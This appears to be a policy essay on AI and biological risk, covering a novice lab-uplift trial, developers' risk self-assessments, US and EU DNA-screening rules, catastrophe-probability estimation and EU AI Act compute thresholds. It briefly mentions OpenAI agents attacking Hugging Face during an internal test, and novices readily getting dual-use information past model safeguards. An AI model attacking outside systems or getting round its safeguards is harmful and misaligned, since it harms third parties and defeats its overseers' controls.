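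Design tools can also be much smaller than chatbots. Hindustan Times notes that a relatively small model, trained further on good biological data, can produce new designs. A rule that covers only models trained with very large amounts of computation could therefore miss such a model.

How much AI adds to the danger depends on who uses it. If 1,000 untrained people each had a one in 100,000 chance of causing an outbreak, and ten trained teams each had a one in 100 chance, the expected number of outbreaks would be 0.01 from the novices and 0.1 from the teams. Tripling the novices' chances would add 0.02 expected outbreaks, while raising the teams' chances by half would add 0.05. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows why evidence about novices is not enough to judge how much AI adds to the risk from trained teams.

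Most of the early evidence came from written tests. The non-profit SecureBio developed one with 322 questions on how to fix failed virology experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the parts they took, while novices with help from AI models scored 28 per cent. The latest models alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. The novices evidently failed to obtain, or did not trust, much of the information the models could provide, although the scores come from different studies and may not be strictly comparable. Despite the models' safeguards, about 90 per cent of the novices in the study reported little difficulty in obtaining information with possible dangerous uses.

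### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Laboratory work is harder than answering questions because it also takes tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, one of the trial's organisers recalled in a piece for METR (2026). It remained unclear whether such a model could help novices do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Earlier hands-on studies had mostly been very short or involved ten people or fewer.

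In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with minimal experience in biology eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. It randomly assigned them to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

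Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the models gave no statistically significant advantage on this measure, which gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". The trial is good evidence against a threefold improvement but provides little evidence about a smaller one. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and 6 points would have nearly doubled the success rate. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished instead of four, the difference would not have been statistically significant on a standard test.

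The team did see some signs that AI helped modestly, as people with AI finished some tasks earlier and needed fewer attempts. In an analysis it had not planned in advance, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because the interval extends below 1, AI may also have made success less likely. If a factor of 1.4 had applied independently to each of three tasks, the chance of completing all three would have been about 2.7 times as high, and some 14 people in the AI group would have done so. Only four did, so any gains on single tasks did not multiply.

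Models that did so well on written tests may have helped so little partly because some participants used them poorly. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, though a model can comment on a photograph of an experiment, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. SecureBio and RAND later examined the participants' conversations with the models, and *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models often gave wrong advice. The lack of tacit knowledge was therefore not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often.

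This finding matters for the future because more accurate models reduce whatever part of the novices' difficulty came from bad advice. Better chatbots might not have helped much if the novices had failed only because they lacked hands-on skill. But Rodriguez and colleagues assessed the advice without testing it on a new group of novices in a laboratory, and a person can follow correct instructions and still fail. By autumn 2026, apparently no one had published a trial of the same kind with that year's models.

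SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) disagree with those who expect inexperience to remain a strong barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that specialists apply the term "tacit knowledge" to almost any laboratory know-how and rely on it too much, since misuse may need only basic skills. Their judgement is informed by about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but that experience is not a test of their claim. The trial offers some evidence against their view, because 144 of the 153 participants did not complete the core sequence in eight weeks, with or without AI.

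The null result shows that mid-2025 models, despite their high test scores, were not effective laboratory teachers for novices in this trial's conditions. Newer models might do better, and AI might still help trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask again. The trial also did not test design tools, or people determined enough to continue for years.

### Developers' judgements of their own models

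AI developers have acted on a lower standard of proof. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times. Active Site's trial looked for evidence that AI help had an effect, and its null result is consistent with the companies' decision because a trial that small cannot rule an effect out.

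Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use known kinds of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help a more capable group to create novel weapons whose damage could far exceed that of past catastrophes. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Both statements can be true if the help falls short of what a novel weapon would require, but that is hard to establish with tests that cannot include building one.

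These are self-assessments by the company that sells the model. Anthropic defines the levels, decides which evidence counts and draws the conclusion. Finding that a model has crossed a level can bring costly restrictions, so the company has a reason to conclude that it hasn't. It also has a reason to be careful, because a disaster would hurt it, and the published warning about Mythos 5 was unfavorable to the company. Outsiders cannot tell which motive prevailed unless they can test the model without its safeguards.

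In a September 2026 report described by Fakti.bg, Anthropic said it had identified and blocked many attempts by researchers to use AI for work that could contribute to biological weapons. It added that the same research could also serve preventive medicine. The number of blocked requests is therefore a poor measure of how many people meant harm, and it leaves out anyone the safeguards missed.

Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in 2026, partly to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times reports that the government is contributing £100 million and that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. The lab could give the public a second opinion on AI developers' claims, but two of those developers may supply most of its money.

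### Who checks orders for synthetic DNA

A biological design is harmless until someone makes it. Laboratories order much of their synthetic DNA from specialised companies, so those companies have a chance to stop a dangerous order. Gammack describes the checks from a supplier's point of view in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The company compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

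Many suppliers screen orders voluntarily under a common industry protocol. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win business from those that screen. Gammack wants a law that requires all suppliers to screen. As a supplier, he has an interest in burdening rivals who screen less, but this does not make his argument wrong.

The US government first tied research money to screening of nucleic acid (DNA and RNA) synthesis in April 2024. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), recipients of federal life-science funding were to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, and on 5 November 2026 the White House issued its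 successor, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6).

CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describe how the new policy divides the work:

- Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from approved suppliers. The health department keeps the public list of these suppliers with the agriculture department.
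- Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, through a verified screening service. They must also check the customer, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the standards, maintains the list of dangerous sequences and tests screeners and suppliers with mock attacks.
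- Screening services report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.

A benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the buyer's laboratory, may run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, apart from limited offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The requirements take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027.

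The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal research money, so a supplier with only private customers has no duty to screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reactions gathered by the journal *Science*, describes other gaps. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, worries that orders below the 50-unit limit escape the checks. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines, and that researchers can alter organisms without ordering a complete synthetic sequence. Both still think screening is worthwhile.

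Congress could close the gap for private buyers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill, introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in January 2026, that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers in general. A related bill is before the House of Representatives, but neither had become law by November 2026. Support for such a requirement is unusually broad. In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), life scientists, security experts and former White House officials call for mandatory screening and record-keeping, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also backed the call. AI companies stand to gain, since the cost would fall mainly on DNA suppliers.

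American law also cannot bind a supplier that sells only abroad. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which proposes a screening agreement between the two countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that many suppliers may adopt screening without a treaty if they must screen to sell to American buyers. That would work for firms that want American customers but have little effect on other firms. The British government has published DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, and the European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, as the advocacy group ARI (2026) notes.

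*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. It calls for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screened and 90 per cent of those recognised a given sequence, an order for it from a randomly chosen supplier would fail 72 per cent of the time. If someone ordered it from three randomly chosen suppliers, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would fill the order, but a 98 per cent chance that at least one would flag it. Reporting flagged orders to the authorities is therefore at least as important as refusing them. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep bad actors from finding out which suppliers are lax, since they could then order only from those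 and avoid being flagged.

This calculation assumes that suppliers make independent mistakes. If they all used a common list and algorithm from NIST, the weakest screeners would improve, but a sequence missing from the list could then pass every supplier (a common-mode failure). AI makes this more likely, because design tools may produce a sequence that has a dangerous function without resembling anything in a database. US standards were due to switch from screening for resemblance to screening for function on 13 October 2026. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported eleven days before that date that the promised guidance on screening for function had not appeared.

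### Governing one surprise at a time

Synthetic biology is the redesign of living systems for useful purposes. In *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology*, Undheim (2024) compares governing the field to a game in which a player hits one mole and another pops up elsewhere. He expects AI to speed up synthetic biology and keep producing new hazards, so early-warning systems and rules will have to change constantly. He does not see this as a reason to stop research and argues that safety and a large biotechnology industry can advance together.

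His evidence is a review of 204 sources, of which 169 were peer-reviewed papers. Only 81 of those papers explicitly discussed AI's effect on synthetic biology, and just five dealt with generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The review shows how little researchers had written about the problem by early 2024, but it does not compare reactive rules with any alternative.

The history of DNA screening supports his view as a description. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace American practice back to 2002, when scientists built a virus from chemicals, and call what followed "a progression of reactive steps". Companies then developed voluntary screening software, and federal funding rules came two decades later. Meanwhile, the technology kept advancing. The 2024 framework initially had suppliers examine stretches of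 200 nucleotides (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025), and the 2026 policy covers orders as short as 50.

Some of the delay had little to do with surprises, however. The White House issued the 2026 policy 15 months after its deadline, although the main gaps were already well known. Some of the work is also preventive. NIST's mock attacks are meant to find weaknesses before an attacker does. In May 2026, RAND and the organisation Helena gathered 15 experts to turn proposed safeguards against AI-enabled biological threats into practical plans.

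The comparison with the game fails in an important respect, because missing one contagious agent may lead to a pandemic, while a player who misses one mole can hit the next. Repeated adjustment is a sensible way to update lists, tests and rules, but a poor way to discover that a safeguard does not work. Partly for this reason, Gronvall argues for spending more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

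Undheim also hypothesizes that most, if not all, AI development should immediately come under the rules for dual-use research, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. This goes too far, because most AI products have no connection with biology, and reviewers with thousands of them to examine would have less time for the few that matter. A narrower proposal by Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey in *Nature*, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, would update dual-use research policy to reflect the risks from AI. That is easier to defend, provided the rules also cover design tools and private laboratories.

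If governance has to be reactive, it should be quick. The 2026 policy requires a review at least every four years, and NTI wants Congress to require a review of binding rules every two years. Active Site ran its trial in the summer of 2025, and by November 2026 newer models were giving better advice than the ones it had tested. NIST could update its list and tests between reviews, but the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

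## Estimating how likely a global catastrophe is

The examples about biological attacks used invented odds because nobody knows the real ones. But to decide how much to spend on preventing a global catastrophe, a government needs some idea of how likely one is. Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires. If 3,000 out of a million similar houses burned last year, the chance is about 0.3 per cent a year, and they can check the estimate against next year's count. Counting does not work for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because there has been none since the Second World War, and perhaps none since the Black Death in the fourteenth century.

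### What 80 quiet years can show

Eighty years without such a catastrophe do limit how high the risk can be, but the limit is loose. If the annual probability is a constant *p* and the years are independent, the chance of 80 quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰. Statisticians commonly reject a value of *p* that would make the observed record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value that passes this test solves (1 − *p*)⁸⁰ = 0.05, which gives

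*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037.

An annual probability as high as 3.7 per cent is therefore still compatible with the record at the 95 per cent level, and so is a probability of zero. At 3.7 per cent a year, the chance of a catastrophe within the next century would be 98 per cent. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

To conclude from this that there is a 95 per cent chance that the true probability lies below 3.7 per cent, we would also need a prior, an estimate made before looking at the evidence. Two standard priors, both meant to be neutral, give average estimates of 1.2 and 0.6 per cent from the same 80 years. In most sciences, new data soon outweigh the prior. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) points out that data on human extinction and similar disasters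 are too sparse for that, so the choice of prior matters far more. Some philosophers have tried to derive a prior by reasoning about where we probably stand in human history. Their results range from a less than 2.5 per cent chance that humanity dies out within 5,100 years to a 20 per cent chance that it dies out within a century.

The calculation also assumes that *p* has stayed constant, although people have developed nuclear arsenals, mass air travel, gene synthesis and AI in those 80 years. If the risk had instead doubled every ten years, the same 80 years without a catastrophe would be compatible with an annual probability of about 19 per cent today. A longer record of six centuries without a catastrophe would lower the limit to 0.5 per cent, but none of these technologies existed for most of that time. A record that covers only the new technology is too short, since four years of widely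 used chatbots allow an annual probability of up to 53 per cent.

Risk may also have fallen. Beard and colleagues cite one researcher who thinks that air travel, megacities and factory farms have made pandemics more likely than history suggests, and another who points to rising safety standards in laboratories. (Extinction poses a further problem. If it had happened, nobody would be here to count it, so a clean record is the only kind anyone can observe.)

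### What the uncertainty does to policy

A catastrophe that killed 10 per cent of today's 8.2 billion people would cause 820 million deaths. Multiplying this number by the annual probability of such a catastrophe gives the expected number of deaths per year. The table shows the results for three probabilities and adds two hypothetical prevention programmes. One costs 10 billion dollars a year and halves the risk, and the other costs 500 billion dollars a year and reduces the risk by 90 per cent.

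| Annual probability | Chance of 80 quiet years | Expected deaths a year | Cheap programme, cost per expected life saved | Costly programme, cost per expected life saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 8,200 | $2.4 million | $68 million |
| 0.1% | 92% | 820,000 | $24,000 | $680,000 |
| 1% | 45% | 8.2 million | $2,400 | $68,000 |

Expected deaths differ by a factor of 1,000 between the first row and the last, yet 80 years without a catastrophe would be unsurprising in all three. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at a little over 13 million dollars. By that standard, the cheap programme is worth its cost at every probability in the table, while the costly one is not worth it at 0.001 per cent but easily is at 0.1 per cent. Uncertainty about the probability is therefore a poor reason to reject cheap precautions, but it makes it very hard to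 decide on expensive ones.

The table assumes a loss of exactly 820 million lives, but a real hazard could kill more or fewer. In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a reply to Beard and colleagues, Baum (2020) argues that analysts have to consider probability and severity together. The probability of a catastrophe means little until analysts specify how severe an event must be to count as one.

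### Asking experts

Tonn and Stiefel (2013) found that none of the existing estimates of the risk of human extinction rested on a rigorous method. Beard and colleagues (2020) reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. About 45 per cent of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion. The reviewers graded the methods informally on four criteria, and no method did well on all of them.

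| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Adapted large simulation | High | High | Very low | High |

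A survey draws on the knowledge and intuitions of many experts and usually reports their median answer. Their mistakes tend to cancel out if they are independent, but experts who attend the same conferences may well make the same mistakes. Multiplying the median answers to two questions can also give a different result from the median of the experts' overall estimates. Suppose three experts put the chance that someone builds a superhuman AI at 90, 50 and 10 per cent, and the chance that it would then cause a catastrophe at 1, 50 and 90 per cent. Their overall estimates are 0.9, 25 and 9 per cent, so the median is 9 per cent, whereas multiplying the two median answers gives 25 per cent.

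Structured methods are designed to improve experts' answers before combining them. In the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions over several rounds. After each round, they see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons and can revise their own. Careful questioning can make a large difference. Beard and colleagues describe how the researcher David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first they disputed that this could happen. When he asked for a fundamental reason why not, and then what such a disease would have to be like, they gave useful and fairly consistent answers, and only one still called it impossible. But none of them would let him quote them because they feared for their reputations, which is a problem for any method that depends on experts speaking frankly.

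The largest attempt so far to estimate the likelihood of a global catastrophe ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, its 169 participants were experts on the various hazards and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams, with prizes for accuracy. The median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 9 per cent, and the median expert put it at 20 per cent. The gap was proportionally wider for catastrophes caused by AI, at about 2 per cent for superforecasters and 12 per cent for experts. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the AI estimates come to about 0.03 and 0.16 per cent a year, or at least 230,000 and 1.3 million expected deaths annually.

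Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, although both groups had incentives to share their best arguments. The organisers had hoped the discussion would combine the superforecasters' skill and the experts' knowledge into a shared estimate, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts.

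By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and these showed that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what then happened on four measures of AI progress, and experts 24.6 per cent. On one of the four, gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent. Someone can foresee fast progress and still be wrong about whether it kills anyone, so the experts' better forecasts on these measures don't show that they are right about catastrophe. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their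 estimates of long-run risk. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Another problem with betting markets is that nobody can collect winnings after human extinction. Beard and colleagues suggest markets on lesser events instead, such as whether a terrorist group will detonate a nuclear weapon.

### Fault trees, simulations and near misses

To build a fault tree, engineers start from the disaster and work backwards through the failures that could cause it. They join these with "and" gates, where all the failures must happen, and "or" gates, where one is enough. They then use the probabilities of the basic failures to calculate the probability of the disaster, and the tree helps them see which repair would lower it most. Engineers multiply the probabilities at an "and" gate. As with the twenty hospitals that shared a data centre, the result is far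 too low if one event, such as a power cut, can disable every safeguard at once. The tree also omits any route to disaster that its makers did not think of.

A Bayesian network can represent the power cut because it records how likely each failure is, given the state of everything that influences it. Someone has to supply those probabilities, and a failure with ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs 1,024 of them. Beard and colleagues consider these networks more rigorous than fault trees but found that nobody had yet applied one directly to existential risk.

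A simple, clear formula can still give unreliable results, because the uncertainty usually lies in the inputs. Two groups of scientists estimated the risk that research on more transmissible influenza would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape control, but they disagreed about those inputs, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

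In a simulation, researchers fit equations for how a system behaves to data, then run them many times with varied assumptions to see which outcomes occur and how often. Researchers have adapted models of influenza, the climate and asteroid orbits in this way, and Beard and colleagues consider simulation, when done well, the most rigorous method. But most such models describe ordinary conditions, so when one run in 10,000 ends in catastrophe, it is hard to know whether the modeller has found a real danger or a flaw in the equations. Beard and colleagues found no one applying this method to AI, and it is unclear what equations such a model would use.

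Near-miss analysis gets more information from a record without disasters by counting events that almost became disasters. Suppose asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth with an annual probability of 0.4 per cent. There is then a 67 per cent chance that none hits in a century, and someone who counted only impacts would conclude that the risk was zero. But suppose 40 of them crossed a disc around the Earth ten times as wide as the planet during that century. The disc has 100 times the Earth's cross-sectional area, so, ignoring gravity, about one in 100 asteroids crossing it would be expected to hit. This gives the correct rate of 0.4 impacts per century.

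Nobody has a reliable way to calculate how often near misses in human systems would become catastrophes. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was plainly a warning, but no one can say whether one such incident in a thousand or one in a billion would grow into a catastrophe. One analyst may also see the incident as evidence that a system nearly failed, while another may see evidence that its defences worked. The choice of evidence can be biased too. Beard and colleagues criticise a well-known estimate of the risk of nuclear war, based on the Cuban missile crisis, because its author openly picked evidence that would not make him look alarmist.

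### How connections distort the estimates

All of these methods get harder to use when failures spread. Losses in connected systems are often heavy-tailed, meaning that most events are small but a few enormous ones cause much of the total damage. Analysts commonly describe such losses with a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α. Suppose outbreaks with more than 10,000 deaths occur once a decade on average, and an analyst wants the annual chance of one that kills more than 820 million, or 82,000 times as many. That chance is about one in 2,900 if α = 0.5, one in 820,000 if α = 1, and one in 235 million if α = 1.5. The record of small outbreaks may not be good enough to tell these values apart. Some researchers have assumed a power law for deaths from biological attacks, while another assumed a distribution for influenza in which very large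 events are much rarer than a power law implies.

Hazards can also make one another more likely. Two independent hazards that each have a 1 per cent chance of occurring in a given year will strike in the same year once in 10,000 years on average. If the first raises the chance of the second to 20 per cent, for example because a cyberattack disables the laboratories that would detect an outbreak, they will coincide once in 500 years. Asking AI experts about AI and virologists about viruses, then adding up their answers, misses this effect. Arnscheidt and colleagues concede that describing risk as a hazard that occurs with some probability, as they do, works poorly for hazards that interact or build up slowly. They place global catastrophes under "deep uncertainty", where people do not know or agree on the possible outcomes or their likelihoods.

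Forecasts can also change what they predict. For example, a catastrophe might have a 4 per cent chance if nobody acts, and governments might cut that risk by one percentage point for every point in the official forecast. A forecast of 4 per cent would then reduce the risk to zero, and a forecast of zero would leave it at 4 per cent, so only a forecast of 2 per cent would be accurate. A warning can also raise the risk, as when a report that a bank is weak starts a run on it, or when a prediction of powerful AI leads companies to race to build it. Beard and colleagues therefore assume that people will keep reducing risks about as much as they do now. They suspect that this assumption usually makes estimates too high, although economic development may also make global systems more fragile.

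### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a trustworthy probability comes either from a set of similar past cases, which insurers have, or from a well-tested theory, which astronomers use to track asteroids. Neither exists for extinction caused by AI, so they think a forecaster's estimate is a feeling expressed as a number rather than a measurement.

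They also doubt that anyone has shown skill at forecasting rare disasters. Forecasters are usually judged by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. If an event has a true chance of 0.1 per cent and a forecaster says 1 per cent, the error adds on average only 0.00008 to a score that runs from 0 to 1. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every remote danger tenfold and still rank among the best. The tournament results support this doubt, since accuracy on near-term questions did not show whose estimates of long-run risk to believe.

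Defenders of these estimates mostly accept that they are poor but say that policy needs them anyway. Beard and colleagues argue that governments and funders have to rank dangers and weigh risks against each other, and cannot do so without numbers. For instance, they may have to judge research that could both prevent a pandemic and cause one. Baum wants analysts to start from the decision at hand rather than treat the estimate as an academic exercise. The writer Scott Alexander has defended probabilities for one-off events because they are clearer than words. "Unlikely" can mean one chance in five to one official and one in a thousand to another.

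If each life is valued at 13 million dollars, the costly programme in the table is better than the cheap one when the annual probability of catastrophe exceeds about 0.011 per cent. A government that chooses the cheap programme is acting as if the probability were lower, even if it never states a number. Officials only need to judge whether the risk is above or below 0.011 per cent, which is easier than estimating it precisely. For AI, the median superforecaster and the median expert both put the risk above that threshold, so their long disagreement would not have affected this choice.

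Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this relies on the forecasts they reject, and that the programme's effect is as uncertain as the risk. Relying on such forecasts is most dangerous when the imagined loss is so large that even a minute probability seems to justify almost any measure, because no method described here can distinguish 0.01 per cent from 0.0001 per cent. Their objection is therefore convincing when a costly or coercive policy depends on one such figure, but less convincing when rough estimates are used to compare risks or to work out how high a probability would justify a policy.

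### Deciding without a reliable probability

The best-known alternative is the precautionary principle. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This modest version would support the cheap programme. Stronger versions would require developers to prove that a product is safe before they could sell it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that a strong version, applied consistently, forbids everything, because inaction carries risks too. For example, delaying an AI system might also delay a vaccine.

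Analysts who use robust decision-making test each policy against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in all of them, so they don't have to decide which probability is right. One version compares regret, which is how much more a policy costs, including the value of the lives lost, than the best available choice would have. At an annual probability of 0.001 per cent, the regret from picking the costly programme is about 450 billion dollars a year. At 0.1 per cent, the regret from picking the cheap one is about 3.8 trillion. A government that wants to keep its largest possible regret small should therefore choose the costly programme. But if the analysts consider no probability above 0.01 per cent, the cheap programme is better in every case. The result depends on the range of probabilities they choose, and people who disagree about the probability are likely to disagree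 about the range too.

Narayanan and Kapoor give similar advice. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would still be worthwhile if the risk turned out to be negligible. Such policies are easier to agree on, but this approach excludes any measure that would be worthwhile only if the danger is real, such as a long pause in development.

*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an OECD blog post of 4 December 2026 by Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, takes up the same problem. It gives their own views, not official OECD advice, and presents a guide by three researchers, written with support from the Montreal AI institute Mila. The guide suggests that instead of concentrating on predictions, policymakers could make society less vulnerable, limit how far harm spreads and keep the ability to change course as they learn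 more. In the post's example, we may know that AI can help with some of the tasks involved in cyberattacks but be unable to estimate how many more attacks there will be. A hospital that can work offline is better protected however many attacks there are. Still, a government has to decide how many hospitals to equip and what to give up in return, and for that it needs at least a rough estimate of the danger.

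Waiting for better evidence is also a decision, and Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé note that conclusive data may arrive too late to prevent harm. They also note that the share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7 per cent in 2023 to 20.2 per cent in 2025. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews with 16 officials and other policy specialists, several of whom described governance as highly reactive and thought that better systems would come only after a disaster of some size. A government that wants to act earlier, and to reverse a measure that proves unnecessary, has to decide in advance which observations would make it change its policy.

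## Thresholds and indicators that regulators use

Regulators cannot observe the risk from an AI model directly, so those who want to commit themselves in advance rely on stand-ins such as the computation used to train the model, its test results and the number of reported accidents. Traffic police similarly measure a car's speed because they cannot measure its chance of a crash, although some fast drivers are safe and some slow ones are not. Each AI indicator is also sometimes wrong, and how much that matters depends on what follows from it. An error that makes a company file an unnecessary report is tolerable, but one that lets a dangerous model onto the market may not be.

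### Training compute

The EU regulates general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Capabilities are hard to measure, so lawmakers chose to use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a sign of them. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the threshold as 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Regulators presume that a model above this threshold has high-impact capabilities and therefore carries systemic risk as the AI Act defines it. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

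Developers can estimate the figure with a rule of thumb,

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, the pieces of text it learns from. They can also count chips. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days. Companies plan such runs long ahead, so, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, the Act's recitals expect them to know before training ends that they will cross the line. No test of a finished model gives such early notice.

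Training compute is a poor measure of risk when the danger comes from dependence on a model. A hypothetical model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take about 7 × 10²³ operations to train, or 7 per cent of the threshold, even if most of Europe's hospitals used it to rank emergency patients. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, even if nobody used it. The extra duties would apply to the second developer but not the first. Hacker and colleagues warn of both errors. Moving the threshold would not help, because any threshold low enough to include the hospital model would also include the unused one.

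According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the unused model's developer can contest the presumption only by showing that the model's capabilities do not create the risk, so a lack of customers is not a defence. This is less unfair than it looks, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, and thieves could steal a model that has no customers.

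The Commission can designate the hospital model even though it is below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, test results and reach. Officials presume that a model's reach gives it a high impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But if a dozen software companies build on the hospital model and sell their products to thousands of hospitals, its developer may have only a dozen registered business users. The developer could also object that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced capabilities, which this model lacks.

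Companies have a reason to correct only one of the two errors. A company whose model is wrongly placed above the threshold gains by contesting its status and has the evidence to do so. But a company has no reason to report a risky model that falls below the threshold, so the Commission has to find such models itself.

The threshold also becomes outdated as developers find ways to reach the same ability with less computation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, rivalled leading American models on several tests in early 2025. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take a quarter of that in 2026. Models can also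 improve by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't count.

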